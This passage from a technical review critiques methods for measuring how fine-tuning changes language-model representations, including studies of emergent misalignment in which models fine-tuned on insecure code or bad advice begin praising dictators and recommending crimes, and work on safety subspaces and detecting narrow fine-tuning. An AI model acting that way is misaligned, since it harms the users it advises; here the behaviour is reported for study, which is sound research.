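Dominant directions are another possible explanation. In one equal-step run, OPT's activations at 90% depth had a Procrustes distance of 0.26, although linear CKA had dropped by only 0.001. A single unchanged direction with about 97% of the variance would produce both values even if fine-tuning had replaced everything else. If OPT has such a direction in its inner layers but not in its last layer, linear CKA would detect change only in the last layer. Reporting PR for each layer would show whether it does.

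A large change near the output can also come from correcting a bias. BERT-base had its steepest slope, about 1.09, when it was fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence follows another, a task it had already been trained on in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the part of the model that makes this prediction classified 88% of the inputs as positive, although only half were. Billa thinks the steep slope came more from fine-tuning correcting this bias than from the model learning a new skill.

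### Layers that fine-tuning depends on

The layers that change most in fine-tuning may not be the ones that matter most to the fine-tuned model. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) tests importance directly by restoring the original weights of a few neighbouring layers in a fine-tuned model and measuring how much the test loss rises. The paper calls a layer critical if the loss rises a lot. For each of five chat or instruction-tuned models, this measure ranked the layers similarly across five fine-tuning datasets, with average rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.87.

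Liu and colleagues could partly predict this ranking before any fine-tuning by averaging each layer's linear CKA with nearby layers in the original model. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the representation changed most from one layer to the next between layers 8 and 14, and hardly at all after layer 15. Layers less similar to their neighbours tended to be the critical ones, with rank correlations of −0.51 to −0.97 across the models and datasets. But in the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, before chat training, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. The prediction seems to work for models that have already had some fine-tuning, but may fail for the first round.

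Even the strong correlations may overstate how closely the two quantities are related. The researchers restored overlapping groups of layers and compared each layer with overlapping sets of neighbours, so both quantities vary smoothly with depth. Two smooth curves can have a high rank correlation without being closely related.

A training experiment by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence. On both datasets they tried, test loss fell faster over the first 50 steps when they trained only the five layers least similar to their neighbours than when they trained only the five most similar. This is consistent with Billa's finding that late layers change most under ordinary training, because a large change near the output may only adjust the format of an answer, while a modest change in a middle layer can be essential to the task.

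Liu and colleagues also asked which components accounted for the shift between layers. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the leading component was almost the same from one layer to the next. The canonical correlations of the top three components dropped sharply at layers 4 and 12, as linear CKA did, but this pattern disappeared with the top ten. On one dataset, the match with linear CKA rose from 0.41 with three components to 0.79 with four. The number of components said to explain a shift is therefore partly a choice made after seeing the results.

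### Singular vectors in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Some studies compare the weights themselves. A singular value decomposition factors a weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are directions in the layer's input, the columns of U are directions in its output, and Σ contains the singular values.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) used this decomposition in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* to study supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They trained LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings count as 10. In the harder test they count as 11, 12 and 13, so a model that has learned only the training rule will fail.

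LLaMA's accuracy under the changed rule peaked after 140 steps of supervised fine-tuning, then declined while its accuracy under the original rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy if it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, but accuracy rarely exceeded the early peak. A broader experiment, with general reasoning data and public benchmarks, gave a similar result. Qwen-2.5-7B's average on benchmarks outside its training area fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning raised it to 54.6.

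Jin and colleagues then tested whether the singular values or the singular vectors of the weights were responsible. Restoring a fine-tuned model's earlier singular values while keeping its new vectors hardly changed accuracy, but restoring the earlier vectors while keeping the new values changed it much more. In LLaMA, restoring the vectors of the first ten and last five layers brought back accuracy under the changed rule. Qwen's accuracy under that rule was much less sensitive. They conclude that rotations of singular vectors matter more than changes in singular values.

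This result is weaker than it sounds because the singular values had changed by at most 0.005, so combining the old vectors with the new values gives almost exactly the old weight matrix. The experiment therefore nearly undid the training in the chosen layers, which we would expect to restore the old behaviour.

Nor are stable singular values specific to fine-tuning. For a small update ΔW, the change in the i-th singular value is approximately

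Δσᵢ ≈ uᵢᵀ ΔW vᵢ

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the matching columns of U and V. If we write the update in terms of these directions, only its diagonal entries affect the singular values, and the rest turn the vectors. A random update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has on average 1/4,096 of its squared size on the diagonal, or about 0.02%. Almost any small update would therefore rotate the vectors and leave the values nearly alone. Applying a random update of the same size to each layer would show whether training does anything different. Singular values were stable in both stages, so they can't distinguish supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning either.

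Jin and colleagues also restored only the top k singular vectors, and concluded that the leading ones store most of the knowledge about the training task. But replacing vectors by rank can damage a matrix. Suppose the 64th and 65th directions have nearly equal singular values and swap ranks during training. Restoring the top 64 vectors would then leave the matrix with one of these directions twice and without the other. The resulting loss of accuracy would not be evidence of what the model had stored there.

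The same paper gives more direct evidence by testing a training method that removes the part of each gradient that would change the weights within the top singular directions. In preliminary tests, models trained this way kept more accuracy under changed conditions late in supervised fine-tuning, with comparable accuracy on the training task. The method prevents every change in those directions, including changes in the singular values, so the results support protecting the subspace but don't show that rotation was the harmful change.

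### Angles between full-rank matrices

Individual singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are close, which is a good reason to compare whole subspaces with principal angles instead. But this comparison fails if the subspaces are too large. For example, the left singular vectors of a full-rank square weight matrix span the whole space both before and after training, so all the principal angles are 0 and the overlap is 1, however training changed the matrix.

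Keeping slightly fewer vectors doesn't help much because, as with canonical correlations, large subspaces must share dimensions. For two subspaces of dimension k in a space of dimension d, the overlap is at least (2k − d)/k. The table gives this minimum and the chance level for a width of 4,096.

| Directions kept | Minimum overlap | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,076 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
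| 3,686 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 2,048 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.016 |

A similarity above 99.5% would therefore not be evidence of stability if the researcher had kept 4,076 or more directions. With 64 directions, the same similarity would mean the subspaces were typically within about 4° of each other, far closer than chance. Researchers often keep enough directions to retain a chosen share of the sum of squared singular values. Weight matrices can have fairly flat spectra, so a 99% threshold may retain most of the space. A paper that reports such a similarity also needs to report the retained rank, the width and the chance level.

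The shape of the matrix also matters. In a feed-forward matrix that maps 4,096 numbers to 16,384, the input directions span their whole space at full rank, so the angles between the input subspaces before and after fine-tuning are zero even if the matrix has changed. The output directions span at most a quarter of their space, so the angles between the output subspaces are still informative, with a chance overlap of 0.25 at full rank.

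Even a valid high overlap between the leading subspaces before and after fine-tuning may be unremarkable. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so well-separated leading subspaces will stay close to where they were. The natural comparison is the overlap after a random weight update of the same size.

### From weight angles to activations

A small angle between two weight matrices doesn't guarantee a small change in the activations, because the effect depends on the inputs. For example, a layer with three inputs and three outputs might multiply the inputs by 3, 2 and 0.01. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 1 and 10,000, the outputs have variances of 9, 4 and 1, and their PR is 2.0.

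Now suppose fine-tuning adds 0.1 times the third input to the first output. The largest singular value rises by less than 0.1%, its input direction turns by 1.9°, and its output direction barely moves. The update is tiny by any measure based on the weights. But the third input varies so much that the first output's variance rises from 9 to 109, and PR falls to 1.07.

If the third input were constant instead, the same update would leave centred PR and overlap unchanged. Testing a claim about activations therefore requires running both models on the inputs in question.

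## Testing claims about safety and misalignment subspaces

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned a safety-trained language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. In the original work, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with only 6% of answers to a set of 48.

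A popular explanation is geometric: fine-tuning moves the activations within a small subspace that affects behaviour on many topics. This combines three claims, namely that the subspace is small, that it existed before the fine-tuning, and that different kinds of bad training data all act on it. Testing them requires:

1. A subspace defined on one dataset and tested on another, so that it doesn't just fit the wording of a few prompts.
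2. A chance level for any overlap, and ideally the overlap for an unrelated behaviour, since real activations share directions for many reasons.
3. A random subspace of the same rank as a control for any intervention. Ideally the control also holds as much of the activations' variance, because removing more variance usually does more damage.
4. An intervention that removes the subspace or adds to it, with measurements of both the bad behaviour and the model's other abilities.

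### A persona subspace in Qwen

Nadaf looked for such a subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. Nadaf had the model generate a response under a neutral system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), then ran the same response through the model under two other prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf averaged these differences over each response and kept the four leading singular directions for each of four topics.

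The subspaces for different topics had an average overlap of 0.513, or 657 times the chance level of 0.00078. This could mean that all four principal angles are about 44°, or that two directions are shared and two are unrelated. High overlap also isn't specific to personas, since the same procedure with a contrast in writing style gave an overlap of 0.801 between topics, presumably because formal language differs from casual language in much the same way whatever the topic.

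Persona and style seem to be partly distinct. The persona and style directions common to all topics had an overlap of 0.182, which Nadaf describes as 82% of the persona subspace lying outside the style subspace. But by the same measure, 49% of one topic's persona subspace lies outside another's.

"Pre-existing" here means present before the misaligned fine-tuning. Nadaf used an instruction-tuned model rather than the pretrained base model, and acknowledges that this does not establish where the subspace came from. Extracting a subspace from the base model in the same way and measuring its overlap with the instruction-tuned model's subspace would help show whether the latter came from pretraining.

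#### Removing and adding the subspace

Nadaf then intervened on the subspace. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace, 27.7% with no removal |
| Remove from the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
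| Add to the original model's activations | Up to 45.4% | 0% with a random vector |

The activation results are good evidence that this subspace can produce broad misalignment in this model, and that removing it can prevent misalignment from forming. They don't show that the subspace is specific to broad misalignment. When it was removed, the score for the bad behaviour the model was being trained on also fell, from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf points out that this score uses the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the two would tend to fall together. Removing the subspace may have stopped the model from generalising the bad advice, or from learning to give it at all.

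The random control matches the subspace's rank but, as Nadaf acknowledges, not its share of the activations' squared length. A random eight-dimensional subspace would hold only about 0.16% of it on average, while one extracted from real activations could hold far more. Removing the style subspace would be a stricter control. Nadaf did rule out the possibility that the intervention worked by removing the direction associated with the model's usual assistant character, because removing only the part of the subspace perpendicular to that direction still gave 0.0%.

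Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model reduced misaligned answers by only 36%, while removing a random subspace did not reduce them. Much of the misaligned behaviour therefore persists without these directions, either because it depends on others or because removal at this stage is less effective.

#### The null result for weight gradients

In the gradient experiment, Nadaf prevented the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along the subspace. This did not affect misalignment, and the model learned the narrow task almost as well as usual (0.819 against 0.902).

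A likely reason is that blocking these weight changes doesn't keep the activations out of the subspace. An allowed change in an early layer alters the input to later layers, whose existing weights can then write into the subspace. The activation experiment also trained seven kinds of weight matrix, while the gradient experiment trained only two. This restriction on the weights therefore failed, but the activation subspace may still matter, and a different restriction might work.

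#### Why random directions are a weak baseline

Nadaf also compared the first step of fine-tuning with the change in weights that would most increase the model's preference for misaligned answers. The cosine between them was 0.0192 for insecure code, more than 6,000 times the 0.0000029 for a random direction. But it was higher still for harmless chat (0.0233) and for insecure code with the link between prompts and answers destroyed (0.0316). Any update from real text would therefore look strongly related to misalignment if the only comparison were a random direction.

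Comparing the same code under two framings is more informative. The first step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers about 7% more than the first step on the educational version. This difference was small but fairly consistent across questions. But after fine-tuning, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned with the insecure framing and 4.5 to 8.0% with the educational one, so Nadaf's code experiments did not reproduce the contrast that originally defined emergent misalignment.

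The best evidence for a shared change comes from three other models, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The directions in which their activations shifted had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random weight updates. Comparing these models with ones fine-tuned on good advice would show how much of the similarity comes from training on advice of any kind.

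Nadaf also applied the PR formula to the curvature of the training loss along eight weight directions taken from these misaligned models' updates. PR was 3.55, compared with 7.12 for random directions. A low PR could mean that the curvature was very low in some directions or very high in a few. When Nadaf ranked both sets of curvatures by size, each was higher than the random one at the same rank, so the low PR came from a few directions with very high curvature. This result describes a subspace of the weights, not the persona subspace in the activations.

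### Do evaluation prompts change in the same directions?

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, directly measured how activations changed when they fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code. They compared each model's activations on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. They then took the principal components of the changes on training prompts and used them to reconstruct the changes on evaluation prompts. With 128 components and the last token of each prompt, the cosine similarity between the reconstructed and actual changes was about 0.7 to 0.9.

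This meets the requirement to define a subspace on one dataset and test it on another. However, the reconstruction subtracts the average training change, projects the remainder onto the components, and then adds the average back. If an evaluation prompt's change is the average training change, with length 1, plus an unrelated perpendicular part of length 0.75, the average alone gives a cosine of 0.8. The score rose as Zhang and colleagues added components, so the components contributed something, but only the improvement over the average is evidence for a shared subspace.

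The average change may still matter. Adding it to the original activations of evaluation prompts usually brought them closer to their fine-tuned values at layer 32, with some exceptions at the last layer. Centred PR and overlap don't measure a uniform shift like this, so a study of misalignment that centres the changes could discard the most important part.

Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the representations of evaluation and training prompts in more similar ways when those representations were already similar. At layer 32, the fitted relationship explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction scores, but only 3% when they measured similarity along random directions. At the last layer, the figures were 26% and 4%. This control supports the relationship between prompt similarity and change, but it doesn't provide a chance level for the reconstruction scores. Repeating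 the analysis after fine-tuning on harmless answers would show whether the shared change is related to misalignment.

In a separate analysis, activations from before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50% of the variation across questions in alignment scores after fine-tuning, for both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned models. But the predictions used projections onto 150 random activations, not a misalignment subspace, and some questions may simply be more likely to elicit harmful answers.

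### Small dimension or similar prompts?

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a model that handles images and text, on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. Its misalignment score on unrelated images rose from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100. Because ten components explained 60 to 70% of the variance in the fine-tuned model's activations, Gulati and Raval concluded that the harmful behaviour occupies a low-dimensional subspace.

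The main problem is that the analysis uses the fine-tuned model's activations rather than their changes from the original model. The original might have the same ten-component result on the same prompts. Gulati and Raval fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts each weight update to a chosen rank, and found a low dimension at every rank they tried. Yet the misalignment score on text prompts was only 1.2 at rank 8, compared with 41.2 at rank 128. If the activations look low-dimensional even when the model is hardly misaligned, the low dimension probably comes from something other than misalignment.

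The number of prompts limits the dimension but can't explain the result by itself. The evaluation sets contain 150 text prompts and 250 image prompts, so with one row per prompt, their centred activations span at most 149 and 249 dimensions. A figure caption gives the number of samples as 2,560, but that is also the width of the model's residual stream. With 150 prompts and no preferred directions in the activations, ten components would hold only about 10% of the variance.

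Similarity among the prompts could explain much more. The formula does not centre the activations, so their common mean contributes to the components. Suppose that mean accounts for 60% of the activations' squared length, and the rest is spread evenly over 149 directions. Ten components would hold 62% of the squared length, even though the differences between prompts have no low-dimensional structure. The first component would then stand out alone, but Gulati and Raval report that the curve levels off at around ten components. Groups of similar prompts could produce that pattern, since ten groups with different average activations need up to nine directions to separate them.

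Even if we accept the 65% figure, ten components with that share of the variance could give a PR from about 2.4 to 24, depending on how the variance is divided. A better test would compute PR for the centred differences between the two models, then repeat the calculation with more varied prompts and with a harmless fine-tune.

Gulati and Raval tried an intervention that subtracted the average difference between the models' activations. At best, it reduced the misalignment score from 70.7 to 50.4. This result is evidence about one direction, the average shift, not about the ten-component subspace.

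### Removing the decision to refuse

Different kinds of harmful request may appear to share a subspace only because the model refuses them all. Sharma and colleagues tried to remove this common signal before comparing five categories of request. They pooled the differences between the model's activations when it was told to comply and when it was told to refuse, and found the components most correlated with its preference for refusing. They removed the top two components, then extracted a two-dimensional subspace for each category from what remained.

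| Model | Overlap before removal | Overlap after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.246 | 0.266 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.301 | 0.332 |

Sharma and colleagues argue that the decision to refuse makes categories look more similar than they are. These averages support this claim only for Llama. In the other two models, removing the decision directions slightly raised the overlap, perhaps because the next components were more alike.

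They also removed each category's subspace from the activations and measured the change in the log-odds of refusing. The effect was 147 to 319 times as large as with random two-dimensional subspaces. Random subspaces are again a lenient control, and the other categories are a better one. In Llama, removing a category's subspace changed the log-odds by 4.06 for that category and by 3.71 on average for the others. The gap was similarly small in Gemma and Mistral.

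The subspaces therefore influence refusal, but they aren't specific to their categories. This agrees with the earlier bootstrap results for Llama and Mistral. The interventions used the subspaces as they were before the decision directions were removed, so they don't test the subspaces used for the last column of the table. Sharma and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether misalignment training acts on these subspaces.

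### Evidence against a separate safety subspace

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) examined the weights and activations of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no subspace that captured safety separately from general learning.

The researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the leading singular directions of the difference as the alignment directions. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. The alignment directions contained no more of either weight update than random directions did.

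Restricting an update to the leading alignment directions generally preserved more of its effect on both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy than restricting it to the same number of random directions. In Llama-3.2-1B, the full harmful update raised the average harm score from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale of 1 to 5. When the update was restricted to the leading 75% of alignment directions, the score was 3.66, compared with about 3.55 for the random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions affect behaviour in general.

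Next they fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and removed the alignment directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together. This is the most direct evidence against using these directions as a defence, since a defence should reduce harmfulness without reducing accuracy.

They also measured subspace overlap between updates, using a variance threshold to set k and plotting the chance level for comparison. In the aligned models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. Both started from the same weights, which may explain some of their similarity, but it can't explain why, in models trained specifically for safety, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one.

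For the activations, Ponkshe and colleagues used 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. If harmful prompts used a distinct subspace, the activation subspaces of the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than with that of the mathematics set. They didn't consistently overlap more.

#### Why the results disagree

The difference between weights and activations explains part of the disagreement between Nadaf and Ponkshe and colleagues. Nadaf's gradient experiment also failed, and so did an attempt to subtract the persona component from finished weight updates, where it made up only 0.3% of the update. The two papers therefore largely agree about weights, but Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate subspace in the activations either.

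The choice of k also matters, but a smaller k would probably not resolve the disagreement by itself. Nadaf kept four directions per topic out of 5,120, while Ponkshe and colleagues kept between 1% and 99% of the available directions in their weight projections. A comparison of the larger subspaces could easily miss a handful of important directions. However, Ponkshe and colleagues also compared overlap at low variance thresholds, which keep only the strongest directions, and still found no consistent pattern specific to harm.

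The most important difference between the studies, at least for activations, is the test each used. Nadaf kept the response fixed and changed only the description of the speaker, which isolates the effect of that description. Ponkshe and colleagues compared all the variation across mathematics prompts with all the variation across harmful ones. Suppose the mathematics prompts use 50 directions, and both harmful sets use the same 50 plus one safety direction. If the comparison kept all of these directions, every overlap would be 1, because the smaller subspace always lies inside the larger. The test would miss the safety direction even though it is completely distinct from the other 50.

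The papers also study different behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues trained models directly on harmful answers and tested whether they complied with harmful requests, while Nadaf trained models on narrow bad advice and tested them on unrelated questions. Nadaf's successful intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour, so it doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety and other learning are hard to separate.

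A subspace can be useful for control even if it is not separate from the model's other abilities. Zhu and colleagues' penalty on movement along a safety direction reduced harmful answers but also reduced accuracy somewhat. A direct test of the disagreement would be to fine-tune the models Ponkshe and colleagues used on the same mixed data, while removing a subspace found by Nadaf's method throughout training. If harmfulness fell while mathematical accuracy still improved, and removing a control subspace with the same rank and variance had no such effect, that would be strong evidence for a separable safety subspace.

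## What the measures show about learned features

PR and subspace overlap depend only on covariance matrices, so a careful comparison of two checkpoints shows only whether the variances and covariances of a layer's activations changed on the chosen inputs. Claims about safety, abstraction or forgetting need further evidence because they concern features, the properties of the input that a network represents and that later computation can use. Features can change a great deal while the covariance matrix stays the same.

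### A thousand features in a hundred dimensions

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, although its PR cannot exceed its number of neurons. This is called superposition. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions can't all be perpendicular because there are more features than dimensions. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write this as y = Az, where z lists the strengths of n features, y lists the activations of m neurons, and m is smaller than n.

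Suppose 1,000 independent features with equal variance lie along random directions in 100 dimensions. In suitable units, tr(C) is 1,000, and tr(C²) is the sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of directions, including each direction with itself. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/100, so

PR ≈ 1,000 / (1 + 999/100) ≈ 91

PR would be 99 with 10,000 features and exactly 100 with 100 features on perpendicular directions. PR could therefore drop slightly in a network that went from 100 features to 1,000.

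Later layers can still tell the thousand features apart if few are active at once. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, this takes roughly k ln(n/k) neurons when k of the n features are active. That is 26 neurons for five active features and 150 for fifty, so a layer of 100 might be wide enough for five but too narrow for fifty. PR would be 91 in both cases, because the covariance matrix depends only on the features' variances and directions, not on how sparse they are.

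Superposition also lowers similarity scores between networks. If two networks encode the same thousand features along unrelated random directions, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a linear CKA of about 0.09, and ENSD would be about 8. The scores can also rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Two networks 500 wide that shared only half of their thousand features would score higher, with a linear CKA of about 0.17. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations.

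They then trained sparse autoencoders to recover the known features from the activations. A linear regression from one network's recovered features predicted the other network's activations almost perfectly until there were too few neurons to recover the features. Autoencoders trained without access to the true features restored part of the lost agreement. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports similar increases in agreement for image networks.

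Unrelated random directions are a worst case, though. Separately trained networks may come close to it, but a fine-tuned model starts with its base model's directions, so superposition is less likely to explain a low linear CKA between a fine-tuned model and its base.

### The same subspace with different features

Suppose a layer represents whether a text is French along one direction and whether it is formal along another, with equal variance. If fine-tuning swaps the two directions, they still span the same plane, so the overlap is 1 and PR is unchanged. Linear CKA is also 1, because the swap is a reflection, which doesn't affect linear CKA. But a later layer that used the first direction to detect French would now respond to formality instead.

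A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, can detect this change. A researcher would train one probe for French on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model, then test both on the fine-tuned model's activations on held-out text. If French and formality are unrelated, the base model's probe would do no better than chance, while the new probe would be perfect. If the feature had disappeared, both probes would fail.

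In the superposition example, the leading 100 directions fill the layer, so the overlap would be 1 even if fine-tuning replaced all thousand features.

### What a lower PR leaves open

Suppose a layer represents ten independent yes-or-no properties, each along its own direction with a variance of 1, and the network's task depends on two of them. The layer's PR is 10, and training could reduce it to 2 in at least three ways.

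| Change | PR | Task accuracy | Properties a probe can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the two the task needs | 2 | Perfect | 2 |
| Keep only two that it doesn't need | 2 | Chance | 2 |
| Raise one variance from 1 to 21 | 2 | Perfect | 10 |

Keeping only the relevant properties is a simple kind of abstraction, whereas a network that keeps only irrelevant ones has collapsed harmfully. Amplifying one direction discards no properties, so it is neither abstraction nor collapse. In real networks, low PR has accompanied both better generalisation, as in Ratzon and Barak's networks, and poor text prediction, as in Oskin's failed seeds. Held-out accuracy on the task and probes for the other properties would distinguish the three cases.

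### Variance and importance

A feature with very little variance can decide a network's output. Suppose twenty directions have a variance of 49.95 each, another has a variance of 1, and the network outputs yes or no according to the sign of the activation along this weak direction. Deleting the other twenty directions would not change any output. If fine-tuning instead deletes only the weak direction, which has 0.1% of the total variance, PR falls from 20.04 to 20 and the overlap of the top twenty directions before and after fine-tuning is still 1, even though the network's answers are now no better than chance.

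Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a less extreme version in trained networks. They trained a small fully connected network with 32 binary inputs to report two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on held-out data. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%, according to a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*.

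When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Pushing the activations along the direction associated with each feature flipped the network's output for that feature without affecting the other, except when the push was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller push. Both directions therefore affected the output despite the gap in variance.

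Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since training the hard feature first narrowed it. The rest seems to come from the many ways to compute a complicated feature, since the gap closed when the researchers also counted every pattern in the hard feature's four inputs.

Rare features also explained less variance than common ones, partly because a feature's variance depends on how often it occurs. A yes-or-no feature present in a share p of inputs has variance proportional to p(1 − p). If features shift the activations by the same amount, one present in 10% of inputs has 36% of the variance of one present in half, and one present in one token out of a thousand has only 0.4%. PR measured on ordinary text could therefore easily miss a feature that matters only for unusual requests.

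These biases have no fixed correction because they vary with the architecture and training method. For pictures of single objects, colour, the easiest feature, accounted for the most variance in convolutional networks without residual connections, but shape accounted for more in ResNets. In some fully connected networks, a common optimiser combined with moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) slightly favoured the hard feature.

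The effect of learning order matters especially for fine-tuning, which always comes after pretraining. If the effect carries over to language models, features learned in fine-tuning will tend to have less variance than equally important features learned in pretraining, and PR and top-k overlap will understate what fine-tuning added. The experiments used small networks with known features, so this is only an extrapolation.

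Language models do carry usable information in small components. In the study of words that can be nouns or verbs, Houghton and colleagues found that the interaction between word and class accounted for only 2 to 8% of the variance across tokens. They removed the direction shared by all words of a class, then trained a probe to distinguish noun uses from verb uses of the same word. It was right 90 to 94% of the time in the two largest models, compared with about 50% when they shuffled the labels. (The probe used everything left in each token's activation, so it may have drawn on more than the interaction.)

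The shuffled-label control is worth using in other studies, because a flexible probe can find patterns even in noise. But a probe shows only that information is available. Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as Lampinen and colleagues' pushes or Nadaf's removal of the persona subspace during fine-tuning.

### What similarity implies about decoding

Two networks can have very similar activations and still compute different things. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by the pattern of distances between their activations for different inputs. They found that networks trained on the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features. They give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case of the gap between representation and computation. It lets a computer calculate correctly with encrypted numbers, although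 the intermediate values look random.

The random-target readouts that Harvey and colleagues use to interpret linear CKA can also be used to interpret PR, though only in terms of what a linear readout can extract. If the penalty on the readout's weights is proportional to the total variance, the average squared length of the fitted readouts is exactly 1/PR. With ten dimensions of equal variance, for instance, each contributes 1/100, for a total of 1/10. As PR increases, a representation supports more readouts, but weaker ones.

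They also relate decoding to Procrustes distance, the measure Billa used for fine-tuned models. Scale two centred representations to the same total size, and let P be the Procrustes distance between them and D the average squared difference between their readouts. Then

P⁴/R ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

where R is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y after the same scaling, computed from the absolute values of its eigenvalues because some are negative. A small P guarantees a small D. At a Procrustes distance of 0.28, about what Billa measured in OPT after more training on its pretraining objective, D is at most 8% of its largest possible value for the same R.

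The reverse holds only when R is small. If D is 0.01, P can be at most 0.38 when R is 2, the smallest value R can take, but P can reach 1 when R is 100. Two representations can therefore have quite different shapes even when their readouts differ little on average.

The averaging is also the main limitation of these results, because an average over random targets may not reflect the target that matters. In the example where the weak direction carries 0.1% of the variance, deleting it would leave linear CKA at 0.99999 even though the answers would fall to chance. Harvey and colleagues' framework lets a researcher replace the random targets with chosen ones. For a single target z, the agreement between the two readouts is proportional to zᵀK_XK_Yz, which becomes 0 when z is the deleted feature. A study of refusal, for example, could use labels for harmful requests as its target and report the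 agreement alongside linear CKA.

### When the mean carries the signal

Centring the activations removes any uniform shift, but in narrow fine-tuning that shift can be highly informative. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose such as believing a false fact, giving risky financial advice or playing a word-guessing game. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

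These averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. Minder and colleagues translated the averages into related words, which included "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking. Adding the averages to the model's activations made it write text resembling its training data.

Minder and colleagues then used another language model to infer what each model had been trained for. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases when it had the averaged differences and could put five questions to the models, but in 39% without the differences, even with fifty questions.

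To test whether the shift affected behaviour, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned activation along the averaged difference with the original model's value. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved for Qwen and Llama, which suggests that the shift is a form of overfitting. The result for Gemma was no clearer than the baseline. The baseline used differences between activations at random pairs of tokens, a stricter control than random vectors, which may lie in directions that later layers ignore.

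If the rows of an activation matrix come from several token positions, the parts of the shift that differ between positions remain after centring but may have little variance. A study of narrow fine-tuning should therefore report the mean difference at each position as well as PR and overlap.

The result doesn't extend to fine-tuning in general. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the signal considerably, and adding equal amounts left too little signal for the language model to identify the training reliably. Broad chat training left almost no signal of this kind.

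### Sparse features before and after fine-tuning

Comparing sparse autoencoder (SAE) codes is a more direct way to look for changed features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters separately on four tasks: logical inference (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Chopra then passed activations for held-out examples, from before and after fine-tuning, through public SAEs trained on the original model. The table gives the average cosine similarity between before and after, first for the raw activations and then for the codes from an SAE with 262,144 entries.

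| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996, 0.874 | 0.992, 0.830 | 0.960, 0.557 |
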